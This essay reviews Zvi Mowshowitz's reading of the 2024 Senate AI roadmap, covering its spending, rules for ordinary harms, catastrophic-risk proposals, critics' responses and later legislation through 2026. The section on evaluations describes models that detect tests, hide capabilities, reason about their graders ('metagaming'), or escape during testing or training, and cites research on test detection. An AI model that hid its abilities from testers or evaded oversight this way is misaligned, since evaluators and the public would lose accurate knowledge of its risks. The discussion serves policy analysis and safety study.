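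Mowshowitz was right about government services but mostly wrong about defence. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group described the $32 billion as "non-defense" and listed its military priorities separately, without a total. Ambrose reported that Schumer told reporters the defence spending would probably be about as large as the non-defence spending. Mowshowitz seems to have assumed that the $32 billion covered both. There is a small overlap, since the Defense Department was one of four departments and agencies due to receive money for chip research. But his mistake made the package look about half as large as Schumer intended, and correcting it would have helped the editors' case.

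His other mistake concerned the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The senators asked Congress to fund the accounts in that law that were "not yet fully funded", and Mowshowitz took this to mean allocating money that Congress had already provided. A reader corrected him in a comment. The act appropriated most of the money for its chip programmes, but for science it mostly just authorized spending, and Congress then appropriated less than the authorized amounts. The senators were therefore asking for new money, mainly for science, since the accounts they named include those of the National Science Foundation, regional technology hubs and the Energy Department's laboratories.

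### Two changes to the tax code

Mowshowitz thought Congress could help small companies far more simply through taxes. His first idea was to tax small businesses at lower rates than large ones and favour investment in young startups. A tax break for their employees would help even before a company made a profit.

His second was to repeal the 2017 tax law's change to Section 174 of the tax code, which took effect in 2022. Companies had been able to deduct the cost of research, including software engineers' salaries, in the year they paid it. The change made them spread the deduction over at least five years. A startup that earned $1 million and spent it all on engineers in the United States could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. It would owe 21 per cent corporate tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, even though it had made no profit and had no cash to pay the bill. Mowshowitz called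 the rule deeply destructive and said that fixing it deserved far more attention than "all these dinky little subsidies". He had heard that a repair had passed the House overwhelmingly and then stalled in the Senate, where Republicans wanted concessions and Schumer insisted on the original deal.

Congress made this change in July 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. Companies must still spread the cost of foreign research over fifteen years. The change was the most specific measure Mowshowitz proposed to help startups. The roadmap's main spending request did not become law.

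### What happened to the money

Congress never came close to spending $32 billion. Non-defence spending on AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to CSIS, about a fifth of what the commission had proposed for that year and barely more than in 2023.

By fiscal year 2026, supporters of science funding were mainly trying to prevent cuts. The president proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half. After a record government shutdown, Congress cut it by less than 4 per cent, as APS, the American physicists' society, told its members. COSSA's *Congress Looks Forward to FY 2027 and Eyes Potential Second Reconciliation Package* says the final bills largely rejected the proposed cuts, including those to the National Institutes of Health. These were good results for the agencies on the senators' list, but far short of a tenfold increase in AI research.

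Fiscal year 2027 began without new budgets. Congress passed a continuing resolution that keeps funding at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). This is consistent with Mowshowitz's low expectations of the budget process. Nobody has had a chance to test his expectation that the programme would pay for itself.

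### The rules for ordinary harms

The roadmap's rules for ordinary harms worried Mowshowitz more than its spending. The first was the principle that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI. The senators wrote that where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, an opaque system "may be unacceptable". American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is difficult if a neural network made it and nobody can explain it. Mowshowitz summed up the senators' message to such companies as "Tough". This is harsher than the roadmap, which says "may" and suggests case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses. But he was right that the senators wanted to close gaps in existing law and had no plan to relax it for opaque systems.

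The second was the duty to protect children that Mowshowitz warned small companies about. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group suggested something weaker, asking committees to consider a law requiring companies to take reasonable steps "to consider such risks in product design and operation". A company might comply by documenting that it had thought about the risks, whereas a duty to protect children could make it responsible for the result. Congress could still have written the stricter version, and regulators and courts would largely have decided what counted as "reasonable".

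The senators also proposed considering a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, and reviewing whether to ban or severely limit other uses of AI. Mowshowitz said this gave him a chill. He argued against this kind of rule in his exchange with Dean Ball that month. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, singled out the same sentence.

Mowshowitz's last main worry was consultation. The roadmap encouraged efforts to consult workers, unions and civil society as companies develop and deploy AI, and asked committees to find ways for federal agencies to consider such groups when they buy or use it. He compared this to the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects. In his account, its review requirements received little thought from lawmakers but later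 became a serious obstacle to building anything. If AI rules that applied only to agencies grew in the same way, he argued, the government would struggle to use AI while frontier developers carried on unchecked. If such rules covered the whole economy, they could cripple American AI without stopping anyone abroad.

The comparison shows how a minor clause can grow in importance, but it omits the legal duty that made this possible. Opponents of a project can sue an agency that neglects its duty under the environmental act, whereas the roadmap created nothing that anyone could sue to enforce. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the consultation proposals might also turn out to be nothing.

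Because of these provisions, he claimed that small AI companies had more to fear from federal rules than from SB 1047, which would not have covered them. Rules on children, discrimination, copyright or deepfakes could apply to anyone with a product, and large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over far more customers. His comparison of which companies each rule would reach is sound, but the cost of the federal rules depended on details that nobody had written, including whether small companies would be exempt.

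Mowshowitz did not oppose all of these rules. The roadmap encouraged committees to consider transparency requirements, including best practices for when companies should disclose that a product uses AI. He thought nearly everyone already agreed that an AI should identify itself, and he drafted a rule that would require a label on any message that an AI writes freely and no human has specifically approved, if a reasonable person might think a human had approved it.

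### Critics who found the same rules empty

Many civil-society groups found almost nothing in the same provisions. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected their statements in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said the document was less a roadmap than a treadmill. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, a guest at the eighth forum, complained that the senators had only offered suggestions to "consider" or "explore". The exceptions included the digital rights group Access Now, which welcomed the support for a federal privacy law but found the rest too weak.

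Others thought the roadmap favoured large technology companies. Fight for the Future's *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* accused the senators of pouring tax money into military and private profit while offering almost nothing meaningful on policing, immigration or workers' rights. Open Markets Institute's *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short* objected that the roadmap had no guarantee against the $32 billion going to the companies that already dominate AI, and told Congress to ignore most of the recommendations. The institute's objection is close to Mowshowitz's complaint about missing prices, though it wanted antitrust action and he wanted fewer subsidies.

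The most detailed response was *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Accountable Tech, AI Now and others, 2024), which its supporters called a shadow report. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, said that it and 52 other organisations and advocates supported the report. The report called for enforceable laws in eleven areas, including labour, competition, privacy and climate change, and argued that the forums had delayed legislation for a year. It overstated the roadmap's commitment by saying that it "pledges" $32 billion, which the roadmap only recommended. It also said that the roadmap left out the environment entirely, but the roadmap does ask for data on data centres' energy use, although its stated concerns are costs and competition with China.

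The groups did not reject public investment as such. In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change saw a good deal of common ground with the senators on industrial policy. Sarah West of AI Now was more sceptical and asked where the money would end up in a market that a handful of companies dominate.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The critics doubted that the provisions would lead to binding law, while Mowshowitz asked what such laws would cost if Congress passed them. He could be right about the cost even if no law passed. Settling his claim would require a statute that specifies which companies it covers, what they must do and who can sue them. Whether the critics were right depends on what the committees did next.

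There is also a disagreement about values that no statute would settle. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted audits, a human alternative, and notice to people when AI helps decide something about them. Mowshowitz had attacked a bill with similar duties in 2023, so a law that satisfied Venzke would have confirmed Mowshowitz's fears.

### What Congress enacted

Schumer replied to his critics that the roadmap was only meant to inform the committees, which he hoped would produce bipartisan legislation that could pass before the end of 2024 (Frazier 2024, *The Road to Regulating AI*). The critics' scepticism has mostly proved justified. The main exception is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. The roadmap had supported considering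 a law of this kind. But the duty to remove images falls on sites that host users' posts, so it is little evidence of what a general duty would cost a small AI developer.

The senators also wanted to make sure that laws against child sexual abuse material covered AI-generated images, but this proposal had much less success. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that a House bill to do so had not advanced past introduction by 4 May 2026.

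The CREATE AI Act, which would establish the National AI Research Resource, has made slow progress. Young, Heinrich and Rounds, joined by Cory Booker of New Jersey, reintroduced it in the Senate in April 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved its version 29 to 0 on 25 June, but LegiScan listed no further action by early September (*CREATE AI Act of 2025*, 2025). Also on 25 June, the committee advanced a bill that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, a permanent legal basis (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That bill would authorize funding for the centre but not appropriate the money.

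## What the roadmap said about catastrophic risk

Mowshowitz judged the roadmap twice in May 2024 and changed his mind in between. In his weekly issue of 16 May, the day after the senators published it, he had only glanced at it. He wrote that it was clearly more about "winning" and "innovation", and about sounding positive, than about making sure people survive. He said he would reserve judgment until he could read it properly. In the next weekly issue, *AI #65*, he put the subject off again and told readers, "Don't assume anything until then."

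He still concluded from the glance that Congress was unlikely to pass anything like SB 1047, or do anything else of substance soon, and that this strengthened the case for California to move first. He based this partly on the cautious optimism of Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation. In GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer’s light-touch plan for AI*, Danny Hague of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also thought a comprehensive law was unlikely that year, though he noted that existing agencies and committees could act quickly.

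Later that month Mowshowitz published his clause-by-clause commentary and found it "hard not to consider this a win", or at the very least not a loss. The roadmap was far from the one he would have wanted, but closer than he had expected before he looked at the details. This second verdict does not really contradict his forecast about Congress. He now expected several smaller bills instead of one big one, but he changed his mind about the roadmap because he found most of the safety policies he wanted in the text, under ordinary names.

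### The missing words

The roadmap's vocabulary dismayed Mowshowitz. He correctly counted "existential" and "catastrophic" once each, only in the appendix, and "extinction" not at all. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group used the first two words in one sentence summarising how much the guests at the eighth forum differed in their level of concern. Mowshowitz was also right that the senators never mentioned loss of human control and did not bring up artificial general intelligence (AGI) until the final section, on national security.

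But Mowshowitz's count makes the senators look more reluctant to mention catastrophic risk than they were. Their introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that led them to form the group, and the summary of the eighth forum repeats "doomsday scenarios". Mowshowitz quoted the introduction at the top of his post but left the phrase out of his count.

Mowshowitz guessed that the four senators disagreed about whether to take existential risk seriously. He thought at least one of them had cared enough to get good proposals into the roadmap, but enough scepticism remained to keep out the reasons for them. The senators may also have wanted to avoid being accused of worrying about science fiction. He found the roadmap's silence on existential risk alarming but thought the proposals didn't need to mention it, because a danger to people alive today is reason enough to act, whether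 or not it would end humanity. He thought the right policies would differ only a little between the two cases, at least for now.

This is less convincing for loss of control than for misuse. Several of the proposals would keep powerful AI away from foreign adversaries, and a senator can support them without believing that an American company might lose control of its own model. A senator who does believe that would want rules on how the company trains and uses the model, and the roadmap has much less on that.

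### The proposals and their verbs

At the start of the roadmap's section on AI risks, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". Mowshowitz called this a kind of voluntary regime and asked whether companies would comply, and whether an industry would write standards strict enough to keep everyone alive.

The senators next asked committees to consider a regime focused on the capabilities of AI systems. Such a regime regulates a model by what it can do, regardless of the use its maker declares. Mowshowitz, who opposed regulating AI by its uses, was much happier with this step and called it very good news. He also welcomed the senators' wish to update the rules as research advances.

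The specific proposals are spread across two sections, and each is worded as a request for a committee to do something first. This wording matters because Mowshowitz's summary often omits it.

| Proposal | What the senators asked committees to do |
|---|---|
| Evaluation before deployment | "Develop an analytical framework" for when to require it |
| Proxies for capability | "Explore" them for use where tests are insufficient |
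| Export controls on AI systems | "Develop a framework" for deciding "when, or if" to impose them |
| Classifying very powerful models | "Develop a framework" for deciding when a model should be secret |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | "Consider" the recommendations of two national commissions |
| Security mechanisms on AI chips | "Investigate" whether new powers are needed, and what is feasible |
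| AGI | "Better define" it, estimate its likelihood and risks, then develop a policy |

In his conclusions, Mowshowitz listed the first item as "requiring safety testing of frontier models before release". The senators had only asked someone to work out when such a requirement would make sense, and had not decided who would do the testing. Mowshowitz pointed out earlier in the post that the tester could be the developer, as in SB 1047, an outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR, or the government.

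He likewise listed "compute or other proxies", although the senators named no proxy there. Elsewhere they mentioned the amount of computation as one of several possible bases for regulation that people had suggested to them. Compute is an obvious candidate because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but naming it here was his interpretation.

The proposals on export controls and classification surprised Mowshowitz most. Export controls on a model would be incompatible with publishing its weights, because anyone abroad could download them. He thought national security would eventually require such controls, and was unsure only about the timing.

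The senators wanted to know when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The model is Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons, which is secret from the moment it is created. Mowshowitz did not remember considering the idea before. He wondered whether staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind might need security clearances by 2027.

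The senators went further than "consider" on weapons of mass destruction. They also supported funding for assessing and reducing AI-enhanced threats, for model evaluation tools at the agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal, and for safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens. Mowshowitz thought this might include some real safety work, but he could not tell how much without dollar amounts.

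On-chip mechanisms are hardware features that could, for example, help the government locate exported chips. Mowshowitz favoured looking into them because a government that wants to be able to cut off the supply of AI has to use the choke points it can reach. He had not expected the roadmap to include the idea, or the request to study how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be.

Mowshowitz knew the language was weak, and described the whole document as encouraging another group to consider maybe someone doing something. The senators arguably put nearly all of his agenda up for study but adopted almost none of it. This was still useful from a group that could not pass laws, because a committee that wanted to act could have cited a bipartisan group of four senators.

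### What tests can miss

A regime based on capabilities depends on measuring them. Mowshowitz thought overconfidence in tests was the most obvious way for the senators' plan to go horribly wrong. Some tests make a model look more capable than it is, for instance because the questions were in its training data. He expected private or regularly changed questions to solve most of that problem. He was far more afraid of tests that miss an ability the model has. In about ten minutes he listed more than a dozen ways this could happen, roughly in order of how alarming they were.

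The mildest is a bad prompt. A model that gives a useless answer to a bare question may give a good one if the user writes better instructions or supplies the right background.

Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task, or give it "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. A test that leaves these out underestimates what a determined user can get from the model. This is especially a problem for open models, because a developer cannot take back published weights when somebody finds a better method.

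Developers can cause a subtler failure by removing the narrow ability a test measures while leaving the broader ability in place. A model might fail every question on a bioweapons exam and still know enough biology to help a competent person build a bioweapon.

One of the more alarming items on the list is a model that detects it is being tested and hides what it can do. Researchers have since found that models can often detect tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from both tests and real use. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did.

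In 2026 Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI wrote about a wider behaviour they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people might be grading or overseeing it as well as about its task. In a passage that Zvi quotes in *AI #161 Part 2*, they argue that such reasoning is useful for many purposes. If so, a model could pick it up in ordinary training without anyone teaching it to fool testers. A model that can recognise a test has one of the main things it needs to hide a dangerous ability, though recognising a test does not mean it is hiding one.

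Mowshowitz still wanted as many tests as possible, run by different people with plenty of resources and freedom to probe for anything. He thought testers could be much more confident when they only had to compare a model with a similar one whose limits they knew. But if a developer had used enough compute that a model might go beyond earlier ones, he would not trust a reassuring result. He would want several other kinds of evidence and extreme caution, and beyond some point he thought nobody knew how to proceed safely. The senators would turn to a proxy such as compute when tests could not measure a capability. Mowshowitz would give compute a larger role by also using it to decide when to distrust the tests.

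His second technical objection was that the senators assumed a model is dangerous only once its developer releases it. He thought this was true in May 2024 but might not stay true. The last two items on his list are a model that escapes or takes control during the test, and one that has already done the dangerous thing during training. An evaluation before deployment may set off the escape or takeover, and it comes too late to prevent harm done during training. Companies also use models internally before they sell them. In March 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was aiming to automate AI research in 2028, which a company could do with models it had never released.

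The objection fits most of the roadmap, which repeatedly refers to release and deployment. The classification proposal is a partial exception, since a rule based on Restricted Data could cover a model as soon as it existed. The senators also supported physical and cyber security standards, which can protect unreleased models from theft. Neither measure would do much about a model that caused harm without being stolen.

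### What the silence meant

The economist Tyler Cowen, a guest at the second forum, took the roadmap as a sign that the AI safety movement was fading. According to Semafor, he declared the movement dead in his Bloomberg column but said the work of making AI safer had just begun. In an extract on his blog Marginal Revolution, *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), he dated the movement's peak to March 2023, when many experts signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development. He pointed to the roadmap's support for research and for staying ahead of China, and concluded that the federal government was more interested in speeding AI up than in holding it back.

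Mowshowitz first responded in *AI #65* that people had rarely chosen a worse moment to try to make such a claim come true. After reading the roadmap, he granted that it was full of support for innovation and national security, as expected, but said the safety movement's concerns were "very much here", along with its most important policy proposals.

Cowen and Mowshowitz were partly arguing about different things, since Cowen was describing the political mood and Mowshowitz a list of provisions. A movement can lose influence while its ideas survive in documents, particularly if the ideas have other uses. Cowen's reading of the mood has held up well in Congress. He also predicted that the rush of AI bills in the states would lead to federal consolidation, and two years later the White House was trying to bring that about.

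Thierer was pleased by what the senators had left out. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* reports his observation that they had largely avoided a new AI agency and compulsory licensing or auditing. By Mowshowitz's account, he also welcomed the absence of any attack on open source and of any mention of existential risk by name. Mowshowitz replied that Thierer had been able to miss the subject of existential risk because the roadmap did not name it. He thought Thierer was right about open source only if one ignored how export controls or classification would affect it. Thierer had the stronger case on the text as written, since the senators had not proposed to impose either measure, but Mowshowitz was right about where the proposals could lead.

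Two other readers paid more attention to the provisions than to the vocabulary. The forecaster Peter Wildeford mainly concluded that the capabilities-based approach put a huge burden on evaluations, and he noted that it depended heavily on funding for the agencies that test models and enforce export controls. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, picked out the measures he found exciting, including the on-chip mechanisms. Both readings support Mowshowitz's claim that anyone who looked could find the substance in the roadmap.

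Not everyone in the safety movement agreed that it was a win. The Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". In June the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the petition for a pause, published *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), with recommendations for turning the senators' ideas into legislation.

Mowshowitz wrote that he was not a politician and had neither experience nor expertise in reading between the lines of documents like the roadmap. He also worried that its important proposals would be overlooked among the others.

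### What became of the proposals

By late 2026 Congress had not turned any of the seven proposals into a binding duty on AI developers, and most of the action on them came from the executive branch.

Evaluation before deployment got furthest as a bill, in the testing programme that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2025. The executive branch also returned to the idea. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes discussions in the administration about government review of powerful new models before their release, which Trump's officials had mocked when it was a Biden-era idea. An executive order can change policy quickly, but the policy may not last. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the same compute threshold as the Blumenthal–Hawley bill to decide which developers must report to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

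In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export control rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Congress did not create a version of Restricted Data for AI models.

On-chip mechanisms attracted more interest because they had an obvious use against smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to smuggle more than $2.5 billion worth of chips to China. In *AI #161 Part 2*, Zvi quoted a count of only eleven export control officer posts worldwide and suggested hiring more officers.

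The government expanded its own work on weapons of mass destruction without telling developers what to do. The State Department set up a Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with hostile countries and terrorists that use new technology, including AI, as a weapon. Mowshowitz thought having the bureau was much better than not having it, though it dealt only with enemies and misuse.

The AGI study came closest to becoming law. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. Its task of preparing the military is narrower than what the senators intended, but the committee must consider both the technology and its risks.

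### The White House framework of March 2026

The next attempt to set an agenda for Congress was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page list of recommendations published on 20 March. It recommends that Congress protect children, creators and free speech, speed up permits for data centres, and override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model. Congress would not create a new federal body to make rules for AI.

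Mowshowitz thought the plan's section on protecting speech from federal pressure was excellent, and he was glad that the administration wanted Congress to pass a law at all. But he could not support even a strong version of the plan as written, because it would override state laws where they mattered most and replace them with "essentially nothing". He saw it largely as an attempt to kill two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He said he might accept a well-written bill that exempted such laws.

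In *AI #161 Part 2* he went further and accused the administration of a "complete dismissal of frontier AI risks". This is slightly too strong, because the White House did ask Congress to make sure that national security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for "potential concerns". But that is its only recommendation on frontier models, and it puts no duty on their developers. The White House document does not mention AGI or use the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "doomsday". The senators' roadmap offered Mowshowitz far more, though its omissions had dismayed him in 2024.

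He did agree with the policy analyst Samuel Hammond that the White House's framework was a large improvement on its main rival, a 291-page draft bill that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released two days earlier. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the draft bill as more prescriptive and as imposing new requirements on developers. Mowshowitz noted that it even had a clause on preparing to nationalise AI laboratories if superintelligence was imminent.

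He preferred that Congress override state laws only on matters it had deliberately decided for itself. If it wanted to get rid of state transparency laws, he thought it should pass a federal one or argue openly that none was needed. Republican leaders mostly praised the framework without committing to details. John Cornyn of Texas said it gave Congress "a substantive roadmap", and that Schumer and the Senate Democrats had "wasted time and failed to meet the moment".
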